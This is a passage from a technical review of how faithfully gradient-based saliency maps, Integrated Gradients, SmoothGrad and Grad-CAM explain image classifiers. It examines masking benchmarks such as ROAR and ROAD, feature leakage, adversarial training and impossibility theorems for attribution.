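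SmoothGrad, by contrast, reaches 90% of Grad-CAM's insertion score with half its deletion score. SmoothGrad's insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.481, slightly above Grad-CAM's 0.465. It is hard to conclude from these numbers that averaging gradients fails as a repair.

The benchmark's overall rankings are less reliable than its individual scores. Two of its six measures have identical values in every row of the ImageNet tables, so the average ranks count the same numbers twice. These values should differ, because one measure tracks the network's confidence and the other tracks whether it classifies a partly restored image correctly. The average ranks also differ between the main paper and the supplement. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM comes first in the main paper, but the supplement puts guided backpropagation first, a gradient method that suppresses negative gradients during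 the backward pass.

The paper's medical results suggest that its findings on photographs don't always generalize. On one collection of CT images of organs, ResNet-50's insertion score is 0.533 with Integrated Gradients, 0.435 with the plain gradient and 0.316 with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients also has a better deletion score than Grad-CAM. Since the architecture is the same as for the photographs, this again suggests that the long backward pass is not the whole problem. However, Kowsar and colleagues enlarged small medical images to 224×224 pixels and used separately trained networks, so the reversal could have several causes.

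### Are the settings to blame?

Defenders of the gradient methods can reply that these failures come from poor baselines, paths and noise levels. The ranking of the methods does change between studies with different settings, as it should if they are right. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for ResNet50 on ImageNet. Scores are safely comparable only within a row, because the masking protocols differ between rows.

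| Study | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and McMillan | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.278 | 0.424 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 0.101 | 0.265 | 0.481 | 0.465 |
| Muzellec and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| *Poly-CAM* | – | 0.36 | 0.33 | – |

Integrated Gradients ranks below the plain gradient only in Zhang and McMillan's results. In *Poly-CAM*, it beats SmoothGrad on this network and does slightly worse than SmoothGrad on VGG16 (0.31 against 0.34). So its last place in the activation data is probably not a general property of the method.

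The unstated choice between signed and absolute scores could explain much of Zhang and McMillan's result for Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient avoids this choice because its original formula takes absolute values. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 40 of them on a bird. Noise gives half of the bird's pixels large positive scores and the other half large negative scores, while the background scores are near zero. If the insertion test replaces the 20 pixels with the lowest scores, it removes half of the bird. If the deletion test replaces the 20 pixels with the highest scores, it removes the other half. The class probability falls quickly in both tests, as Zhang and McMillan found. If the pixels were ranked by absolute score, the insertion test would replace 20 background pixels and leave the bird intact.

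Zhang and McMillan probably used signed scores or a baseline other than zeros, though neither can be confirmed from the activation data. If they had used a baseline of zeros and ranked by absolute size, the insertion test would have tended to replace pixels that were already close to mid-grey, and the first block's activations should have changed little. Instead, Integrated Gradients has the largest error at block 1 of the eleven published methods on both photograph collections.

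Still, there is a reason to rank pixels by signed score. In the linear example, signed scores with the right baseline were exactly correct, and a pixel with a negative score did count against the class. If removing negative pixels from a photograph destroys the prediction, the signs are unreliable for groups of pixels, and taking absolute values hides that fault without correcting it. Miglani and colleagues used zeros both as the baseline and as the replacement for removed pixels, and discarding the late part of the path still improved the ranking, so matching the two is not enough to produce the best ranking.

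The defence is weaker on the gap to Grad-CAM. On ResNet50's insertion test with photographs, Integrated Gradients reaches 27% of Grad-CAM's score in Zhang and McMillan's results and 51% in Kowsar and colleagues'. SmoothGrad reaches 70% and 90% respectively. Different settings seem to close much of the gap, but some of it remains in both studies. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would recompute the last-layer activations for several baselines and noise levels, with signed and absolute rankings, while keeping the network, images and masking protocol fixed.

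## The view that a gradient measures sensitivity, not evidence

If the derivative is the wrong quantity, better baselines, paths and noise levels can't fix a gradient map. A derivative measures how the score responds to slight changes in the image, whereas someone who asks why the network chose "dog" usually wants to know how much the score would fall without a given part of the image. The two can differ even in a linear classifier with no noise. If the score is $10x_1+x_2$ and the image is (0, 1), the first pixel has the larger derivative, but the whole score comes from the second.

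The objection is still current. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* argues that gradient and activation methods, including Grad-CAM, do not directly measure the causal relationship between image regions and the output. Three more precise arguments support the objection. Only some of them apply to Grad-CAM, and none explains why the gap would grow with depth.

### Adding the same function to every class score

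The softmax turns class scores into probabilities:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every class score. This doesn't change the class probabilities for any image, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. But it does change the gradient of each score to $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$. If $g$ is 1,000 times the brightness of the top left pixel, that pixel will probably dominate the gradient map for every class.

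In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16. They summed the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every class score. In their example images, this moved the Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores to the upper left corner but did not change those computed from the probabilities. The argument therefore applies to Grad-CAM as published, which differentiates the class score.

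The corner result is slightly odd because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions. In the earlier toy network with two feature maps, Grad-CAM gave 1 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. Suppose we add the two activations in the bottom right corner to every class score. Both are 0, so no score changes on this image, but the Grad-CAM weights rise from ¼ and −⅛ to ½ and ⅛. The map becomes 2 in the top left and ¼ in the top right and bottom left, but stays 0 in the bottom right, where the added activations are. Lerma and Lucas may have used an implementation that multiplies gradients and activations position by position, which would favour the corner.

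Ordinary networks may not contain such a shift. Lerma and Lucas point out that the training loss has zero derivative with respect to the shift, so training would not remove it, and they suggest that the problem could arise unintentionally. But the zero derivative also makes it hard for training to create a shift. For each training image, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores sum to zero, so an ordinary gradient step leaves the sum of the final layer's weights over all classes unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it. With a thousand classes and random initial weights, the average weight starts close to zero, so the average class score should stay nearly constant from image to image. If it does, the probabilities determine the class scores up to a constant, and the score gradients are not arbitrary. Computing the gradient of the average class score in VGG16 and ResNet50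 would test this directly.

The argument also does not explain the measured gap between Grad-CAM and the pixel gradients. In both networks, every path from the pixels to the class scores runs through the last convolutional layer, so a shift within the network would affect both methods. The argument therefore does not predict any particular gap, let alone one that grows with depth.

### Gradients of probabilities

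The obvious reply is to differentiate the probability, as Lerma and Lucas recommended in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). The derivative is

$$\nabla p_c=p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,(\nabla S_c-\nabla S_k)$$

and any shared function $g$ cancels in the differences. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives the same formula for Grad-CAM maps before the final ReLU.

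The formula also shows that the new map has a different meaning, because it compares "dog" with the other classes. If the probabilities are 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "cat", 90% of the weight goes to the difference between the dog and wolf maps. Fur that counts equally for both drops out of that difference. This helps explain why the network didn't choose "wolf". But a masking test removes so much of the image that the main alternatives to "dog" may be quite different classes, and the map then emphasises the wrong comparison.

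Gradients that pass through the softmax can also be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapid ripple, like the one in the earlier SmoothGrad example, can greatly change the gradient of the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability) while barely changing the loss itself. They also note that when a prediction is very confident, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so small disturbances can dominate the map.

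Switching from scores to probabilities doesn't help every method. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), class activation methods tend to do better with probabilities, while integration-based methods tend to do better with scores. The results for gradient methods vary.

### Feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) make a more damaging argument in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image consists of two blocks of 28×28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square patch of lines that carries no information about it. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

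Their networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradients of both a fully connected network and a ResNet18 highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues retrained the networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

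Suppose each image has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. The sign of the score $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$ classifies every image correctly. The score's derivative with respect to each of these five inputs is 1. But if $x_3=1$, setting $x_3$ to 0 reduces the score from 1 to 0, while setting any of the other four to 0 doesn't change it.

Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Each example in their data has $d$ blocks, with the signal in one of the first $d/2$ and noise smaller than $1/(10d)$ in every block. They show that at least one classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a loss gradient that is equally large in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the rest. When they trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-input data, the gradients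 followed this pattern.

The derivative is still correct, since a digit in the empty block would affect the score. Shah and colleagues accept that this reading is natural in hindsight, but they warn that users would take the map to mean that the patch of lines supported the prediction.

The leakage also occurs with larger changes. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad highlighted the uninformative block too, and so did occlusion, which covers patches of the image and uses no derivatives. Covering part of the block therefore seems to change the class score, even though the block contains no evidence about the label and blanking it all out rarely changes the predicted class.

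Shah and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but its formula gives some reason to expect less leakage, because it multiplies each weight by the activation at that position. If no digit feature is active over the patch of lines, the patch gets a score of zero. Multiplying the derivative by the input gives the right answer in the ten-input example for the same reason. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the input, but the lines in BlockMNIST differ in brightness from their surroundings, so the multiplication doesn't remove them. A late feature's activation is better evidence of a digit than a pixel's brightness. But a late unit's receptive field may cover both blocks, so Grad-CAM could also leak.

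Feature leakage could explain a gap between gradient maps and Grad-CAM. It doesn't predict that the gap grows with depth, since the theorem needs only one hidden layer. If a leaky map keeps background pixels instead of object pixels, the masked image differs from the start, which fits the wide gap Zhang and McMillan measured at block 1 of VGG16.

### Does leakage matter on photographs?

To test gradients on ordinary images, Shah and colleagues trained one new network on images masked to keep only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. They then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that the pixels with the largest gradients are more informative.

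For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. With 20% kept, it was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet121, +2 for InceptionV3 and +1 for VGG11. Gradients of the loss gave similar results for the ResNets, so removing the score shift doesn't solve this problem.

But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks can use features that the original network ignored. Zhang and McMillan did not retrain their networks, and they found no such reversal. The plain gradient's insertion score was higher than its deletion score in every setting. Shah and colleagues' own results without retraining also varied between architectures. Their experiments on photographs are therefore weaker evidence than BlockMNIST about what a given network relied on.

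### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes a network robust to small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. It minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The network learns from nearly the worst version of each image within that limit.

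In the ten-input example, this removes the leakage. If an attacker can move each input by 0.35, lowering all five relevant inputs changes the score from 1 to −0.75 and flips the prediction. The network can prevent the flip by setting values between −0.35 and 0.35 to zero and using only the excess beyond that range. After the attack, the signal then contributes 0.30 and the empty inputs contribute nothing, so the prediction stays the same. On the original image, the derivative is now 1 at the signal and 0 at the other inputs.

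Shah and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a network on the ten-input data to resist changes of up to 0.35. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. On photographs with 20% of the pixels kept, the accuracy difference rose to about 15 percentage points for all three additional architectures.

However, adversarial training changes the network as well as its saliency maps. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that maps from such networks are sparser and mostly follow the contours of objects. They also tested networks on photographs whose textures had been replaced while the shapes were largely preserved. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 recognized only 7% of the images it had classified correctly with their original textures. An adversarially trained one recognized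 19%, although its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 54%, compared with 72% for the ordinary network. An undertrained ordinary network with 60% accuracy also recognized 7%, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. The maps look different at least partly because the adversarially trained network relies more on shape. Adversarial training therefore helps someone who can choose which network to use, but it doesn't explain the predictions of an existing one.

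Srinivas and Fleuret interpret $e^{S_c(x)}$ as an unnormalized probability density for images of class $c$. On this reading, the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, to bring this density closer to that of real images, and another with a penalty on large gradients. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the first method and to 76.6% with the second.

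They then used each network's gradient maps to mask the ordinary network's input images, replacing the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean colour. The maps from both altered networks preserved the ordinary network's accuracy better than its own maps did. Another network's gradients can reflect the ordinary network's computation only to the extent that the two networks work similarly. The altered networks' maps may have done better because they locate the object better, which is a reason not to treat a masking score as a pure measure of how well a map explains a particular network.

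*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the output can change, as a link between stable predictions and stable maps. None of this shows whether adversarial training would close the gap in late activations. Repeating Zhang and McMillan's measurements on an adversarially trained ResNet50 would answer that question.

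### An impossibility theorem for Integrated Gradients

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can distinguish between two ways a model $f$ might respond to one feature. Suppose feature $j$ has the value $x_j$, and consider the window from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$. Within it, the model's output might follow the function $g^{(0)}$ or the function $g^{(1)}$, one of which could rise while the other falls. The theorem has four conditions:

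- The attribution is complete, so its scores always add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline distribution.
- It is linear in a special sense. If $f$ is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the same score that its own function would give it alone.
- An open interval of permitted values contains the window, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of that interval outside the window.
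- For both $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, the set of possible models includes every function that equals $g(x_j)$ when feature $j$ is in the window, whatever the other features are, and is continuous with two linear pieces outside it.

Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models that follow $g^{(0)}$, and sensitivity is the lowest probability across all models that follow $g^{(1)}$. A fair coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and no test can improve on this trade-off.

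An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature has a value of 0.8, with a baseline of 0 and a window from 0.7 to 0.9. Two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at 0.8, but within the window one has a slope of +1 and the other a slope of −1. Completeness requires Integrated Gradients to give the feature a score of 1 in both cases, so the map doesn't show whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the output, although the plain gradient does. The general proof works by adjusting the model outside the window until the attribution has the required value.

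The theorem covers Integrated Gradients but not plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, because those three aren't complete. The original class activation map is nearly complete, since it averages to the class score up to a constant. But ResNet50's classification head is linear in the last layer's activations, so the theorem's fourth condition fails there. The theorem might help explain why Integrated Gradients does worse than the plain gradient in Zhang and McMillan's data. It doesn't predict that faithfulness falls with depth, since the counterexample needs only one feature and a few linear pieces.

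The theorem also doesn't cover the simplest masking question, which is what happens when a pixel changes to its baseline value. A window wide enough to include that change also includes the baseline, so with a single baseline image the third condition fails. The earlier two-pixel example showed that Integrated Gradients can still give the wrong answer, but the theorem doesn't explain that error.

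The argument's main weakness is that it concerns the worst case over a very large set of models. That set includes functions in which only one pixel matters within the window, and training on photographs is unlikely to produce anything like these. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three small-image datasets. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the maps predicted the effect on the output. Integrated Gradients was close to guessing, consistent with the theorem, but so were plain gradients and SmoothGrad, so completeness can't be the only problem on images. The experiment was fairly small, with ten pixels from each of 20 test images.

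*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual features. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually strongly correlated, so this result may be more relevant to saliency maps.

### When sensitivity is the right question

Small changes matter for some purposes, such as finding which pixels an attacker could alter imperceptibly to change a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if the gradient exists and the changes are small enough, it can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a feature from models that barely do. Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at the same task. For this purpose, a better insertion score is not a good reason to replace a gradient map with a smoother one.

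For larger changes, they recommend evaluating the network many times on altered inputs. This works, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example with ten pixels, detecting a 1% change in the output from a 5% change in the pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90%, even if the output never changes faster than the input. An exhaustive search over 50,176 pixels is therefore infeasible. RISE and Score-CAM avoid such a search by using coarse masks.

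## The view that the masking test favours smooth maps

Coarse masks have an advantage that may be unrelated to faithfulness, because they leave large pieces of the photograph intact. A class activation map ranks broad regions, so masking leaves holes in the photograph. Masking with a gradient map, which ranks scattered pixels, produces something more like static. If a network handles holes better than static, class activation maps will score higher on the insertion test even when they contain no more information about the network, and much of the measured gap would come from the test.

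### Counting the boundaries

An image of 224×224 pixels has 2×223×224 = 99,904 pairs of adjacent pixels. If a mask replaces half the pixels independently at random, each pair has an even chance of joining a masked pixel to an unmasked one, which gives about 50,000 boundaries. A mask that replaces the left half of the image has 224. The two rows in between are for masks that replace randomly chosen squares, each as large as a grid position in the last convolutional layer of the respective network.

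| Mask covering half the image | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| Single pixels at random | 49,952 |
| Squares of 16×16 pixels at random (VGG16's last grid) | 2,912 |
| Squares of 32×32 pixels at random (ResNet50's last grid) | 1,344 |
| One half of the image | 224 |

So even a class activation map with random values would create far fewer boundaries than random pixels. A real gradient map creates fewer boundaries than the first row shows, because the convolutions spread the gradient over neighbouring pixels.

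Each boundary between replaced and original pixels can act as an edge that was not in the photograph. A 3×3 filter that detects vertical edges, with weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, outputs 0 on a patch of plain sky. If a mask replaces half the pixels at random with a colour that differs from the sky by $v$, the output becomes $v$ times the number of replaced pixels in the right column minus the number in the left. This output is positive at 34% of positions, and its typical size is $1.2v$, against $3v$ for a perfect edge. If the mask instead replaces the left half of the sky, the filter responds only in the two columns next to the boundary, which is less than 1% of positions.

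### What the boundaries predict

On this account the gap should be present from the first layers, as it is in Zhang and McMillan's data. The size of the activations also fits. For a given cosine, the earlier formula for the squared error, $E(1+r^2-2r\cos)$, is smallest at $r=\cos$. This puts a ceiling on $E$, the mean square of the original activations:

$$E\le\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{1-\cos^2}$$

Based on Grad-CAM++'s figures for block 1 of VGG16 on ImageNet, $E$ is at most about 1.6. Switching off every unit in the block would produce an error of exactly $E$, but the error is 2.451 for plain gradients and 3.164 for Integrated Gradients, so their masks can't just be removing activation. Solving for $r$ gives activation vectors at least 1.3 and 1.5 times as long as the original, respectively, which is what thousands of spurious edges would produce. The estimate is rough because the formula holds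 for single images and the figures are averages. For SmoothGrad, the ratio is about 1.1, which is too close to 1 to support a conclusion.

A similar calculation raises doubts about what the early cosines measure. Suppose a mask leaves a share $s$ of a layer's summed squared activations untouched and sets the rest to zero. The cosine is then $\sqrt s$. A smooth mask in an arbitrary place would, on average, keep a share roughly equal to the fraction of the area it keeps. For kept areas of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent, the average cosine is 0.67. Grad-CAM's measured figure at block 1 of VGG16 is 0.682, so it appears to do about as well there as a smooth mask with no information about the network. In practice, activations in masked areas are not all zero, so the match may be partly luck, and Grad-CAM's 0.820 at the first measured stage of ResNet50 is well above the estimate.

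The account also predicts the split between insertion and deletion results. With a random ranking, replacing the lowest-ranked half produces the same kind of image as replacing the highest-ranked half, so the two scores should be equal. If scattered masks are very destructive, both scores will be low, which is a very good result on deletion but a very poor one on insertion. Integrated Gradients comes close to this pattern on VGG16.

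Texture can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the gradient methods would have equal insertion and deletion scores. In Zhang and McMillan's results insertion is always higher, so the rankings contain some correct information. Texture also doesn't explain why the cosine gap for Integrated Gradients widens towards the last layer, or why three gradient methods with about equally grainy maps have such different insertion scores.

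### Retraining on masked images

Masked images of either kind look unlike anything in the training data, so the class probability can fall for that reason alone, as well as because the mask removed important evidence.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to separate the two by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. They evaluated 18 rankings with ResNet-50 on three datasets and trained five networks for each condition.

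Random rankings show how much the unfamiliarity of masked images affects accuracy. When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, the original network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which helped to predict the label. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking, but with retraining it did not fall until they reached the useful inputs.

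Gradient methods did badly on ROAR. With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 66.75% for the gradient and 68.20% for Integrated Gradients, both worse results than removing pixels at random. The next table gives accuracy on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, when the new network saw only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels. Accuracy on the unaltered images was 66.65%.

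| Ranking | Highest-ranked 10% kept | Lowest-ranked 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector, ignoring the network | 44.81% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 57.51% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64% | 60.30% |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 55.32% | 12.40% |

A good ranking should have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. The two columns are almost the same for the three ordinary gradient methods, probably because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed derivative, which can put parts of the same bird at opposite ends of the ranking. When they squared the scores before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, the gradient methods did slightly better than random. The result that gradients are no better than random therefore depends partly on the choice to keep the sign,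 which has little to do with the gradients themselves.

The 12.40% in the last row required averaging over 15 noisy copies as well as squaring. Hooker and colleagues noticed that this method tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. They left the reason for the method's success to later work.

They did not test class activation maps, but other researchers did on CIFAR-10. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM performed well on ROAR and Integrated Gradients performed poorly. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy for Integrated Gradients did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The detailed maps from that paper's own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM's. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's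 maps did better because they were smoother, and when they smoothed InputIBA's maps, the difference disappeared. Gradient methods therefore still trail Grad-CAM when the network has been trained on masked images, but smoothness seems to help in this test too.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining creates its own problem because the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues give an example in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test removes it. The retrained network can still tell the classes apart perfectly from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets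 a bad score.

They make this precise with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term cancels the second only if the mask is hard to recover from the masked image. With a fixed fill colour that never occurs in photographs, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the second remains in full.

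Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the mask harder to recover. They had found that Integrated Gradients and two of its smoothed variants ranked differently depending on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first. With the new filling, the ranking became consistent. Retraining made little difference to the results, so they dropped it, which reduced computation by up to 99%.

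ROAD also removes most of the artificial edges, but smooth masks can still have an advantage, for a different reason. When half the pixels are missing at random, a missing pixel has at least one intact direct neighbour with probability 15/16, so the filling restores much of the picture. It restores less in the middle of a large hole, where there are no intact pixels nearby to copy. A scattered ranking therefore scores badly in a test that removes the most important pixels first, because little information is lost after filling. The same effect should favour scattered rankings when the least important pixels are removed first.

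### Smoothing a map without consulting the network

Song, Cha and Seo's *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) provides the best evidence that masking tests reward smoothness. They retrained a ResNet50 on CUB-200 bird photographs after removing either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same area, so neither mask contained any information about the network.

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
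|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

On ROAR's scale, the rectangle is a far better explanation at every level. Some of squared SmoothGrad's success on the other bird collection may therefore come from removing compact regions, whatever they contain.

Song and colleagues then applied two simple filters to finished maps: a slight Gaussian blur and a filter that replaces each value with the largest in its 3×3 neighbourhood. Neither filter uses the image or the network. They tested both on nine maps per dataset, across three datasets and three removal levels, which gave 81 comparisons per filter. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78. Filtering had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth. Before any filtering, the roughness of a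 method's maps (their total variation) accounted for 82 to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

They back this up with a theorem. If $A$ is the map, $\tilde A$ the filtered map, $X$ the image and $Z$ everything about the network and the attribution method, then

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

Filtering can improve the score even though it can't add information about the network. They show this with an image of two random bits whose class is the first bit. One attribution method always marks the first bit as most important, and another always marks the second. With an even mix of the two methods, removing the marked bit hides the class only half the time. Adding a filter that ignores the map and always marks the first bit makes the score perfect, but the filtered map is then the same whichever method was used.

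Blurring can make a map more accurate even though, by the theorem, it adds no information. Averaging repeated measurements of a length adds no information either, but the average is a better estimate than any single measurement. If all the pixels on a bird matter about equally and the gradient adds independent noise to each, averaging over nine neighbours cuts the noise to a third and ranks the pixels more accurately. A blurred map may therefore deserve its better score. This reasoning doesn't apply to the random rectangle, which contains no signal to recover but still beats random pixels by 43 percentage points when half the image is removed.

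### Newer masking tests

Researchers still use these tests and still find that the results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) evaluates its maps in both removal orders, once with the average colour as the replacement and once with ROAD.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several ways of filling masked patches on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They masked whole patches, so every method's mask was equally coarse. With a "black" filling far outside the range of real scans, six methods had deletion scores from 0.346 to 0.358 (lower is better), and a random ranking scored 0.355. They then blocked the masked patches in the transformer's attention, which removed them from the computation. The methods then scored between 0.336 and 0.417, well below the random ranking's 0.512.

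They conclude that the methods perform close to random with fixed fillings, probably because the images are so unfamiliar. Their results support this only for black. With white, Grad-CAM scored 0.332 against 0.409 for random, and the gap was wider with each scan's lowest intensity. The model was also right on only 57% of 116 test samples. Still, the experiment shows that a bad filling can hide real differences between methods even when all the masks are equally coarse. A convolutional network has no such clean way to leave out a patch, since its filters slide over every position.

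### An optimiser that beats the test

Zhang and McMillan's unconstrained optimiser succeeded even with black images, which contain no evidence for the requested class. This was not limited to VGG16, as the optimiser produced a map for that class in 93 to 98% of attempts, depending on the network. The network's only input in this test is the pattern of black pixels and reference pixels, which is the shape of the mask. Shape alone can therefore be enough to produce a confident prediction.

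This is a serious problem for the insertion score, but it doesn't necessarily make the score unfair to gradient maps, and it doesn't help to explain why they score low. The optimiser found patterns that raise the class probability, whereas gradient masks let it collapse.

The optimiser's success also depends on the filling. In the first version of their preprint, *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, Zhang and McMillan optimised masks against random plain colours and scored them against a blurred copy of the image. On VGG16 the unconstrained masks scored 0.511, below Grad-CAM's 0.624. In the second version, which uses a reference of zeros, they score best by a wide margin. Other details changed between the versions, but the reversal suggests that these masks exploit one particular filling. Scoring every map with a filling that wasn't used to construct it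 would be an easy safeguard.

The activation measures only partly detect the optimiser. The table gives the mean squared error and then the cosine similarity at the last measured layer.

| Masks from | VGG16, ImageNet | VGG16, birds | ResNet50, ImageNet | ResNet50, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimiser | 3.619 / 0.344 | 3.437 / 0.480 | 1.494 / 0.592 | 1.058 / 0.699 |
| Plain gradient | 0.984 / 0.370 | 0.824 / 0.588 | 0.736 / 0.546 | 0.611 / 0.648 |
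| Integrated Gradients | 1.173 / 0.260 | 1.438 / 0.266 | 0.817 / 0.485 | 0.833 / 0.510 |

The ranking of the optimiser's masks depends on which measure is reported. They are the worst in all four settings by squared error, but by cosine they beat Integrated Gradients in every setting and the plain gradient on ResNet50. The optimiser drives activations far above their normal size, to about twice the original length on VGG16 by the same rough calculation as before, and cosine does not measure size.

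In the first measured layer of VGG16 on ImageNet, even the squared error is higher for Integrated Gradients (3.164) than for the optimiser (2.823). An ordinary attribution map therefore disturbs the early layers more than masks optimised to exploit the network. Texture is a much more likely explanation for this than a failure to find the right object.

### Should the activations stay the same?

The activation measurements depend on the assumption that a faithful mask keeps the network's activations close to their original values. Zhang and McMillan considered this measure in their first version and warned that it "would discourage removal of irrelevant features", but they adopted it in the second version.

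For example, suppose a layer has one feature for dogs, with activation 4, and one for grass, with activation 3, and only the dog feature affects the score for "dog". An ideal mask removes the grass and leaves activations of (4, 0), while a poor mask weakens both features by 40% and leaves (2.4, 1.8).

| Mask | Squared error | Cosine | "Dog" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes only the grass | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
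| Weakens everything | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Both measures prefer the poor mask, though it has lost 40% of the evidence for the prediction.

Zhang and McMillan still have two main reasons for looking inside the network. The network's computation takes place in its hidden layers, so a test of faithfulness that ignores them leaves out most of what it should cover. Nobody knows exactly how those layers encode features, so a researcher comparing them needs some stand-in. Both are fair reasons to measure something inside the network, but they don't support this measure in particular.

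The second version does contain a partial answer to the warning. Its appendix derives the clipping rule, which restrains the optimiser, from a penalty of the form

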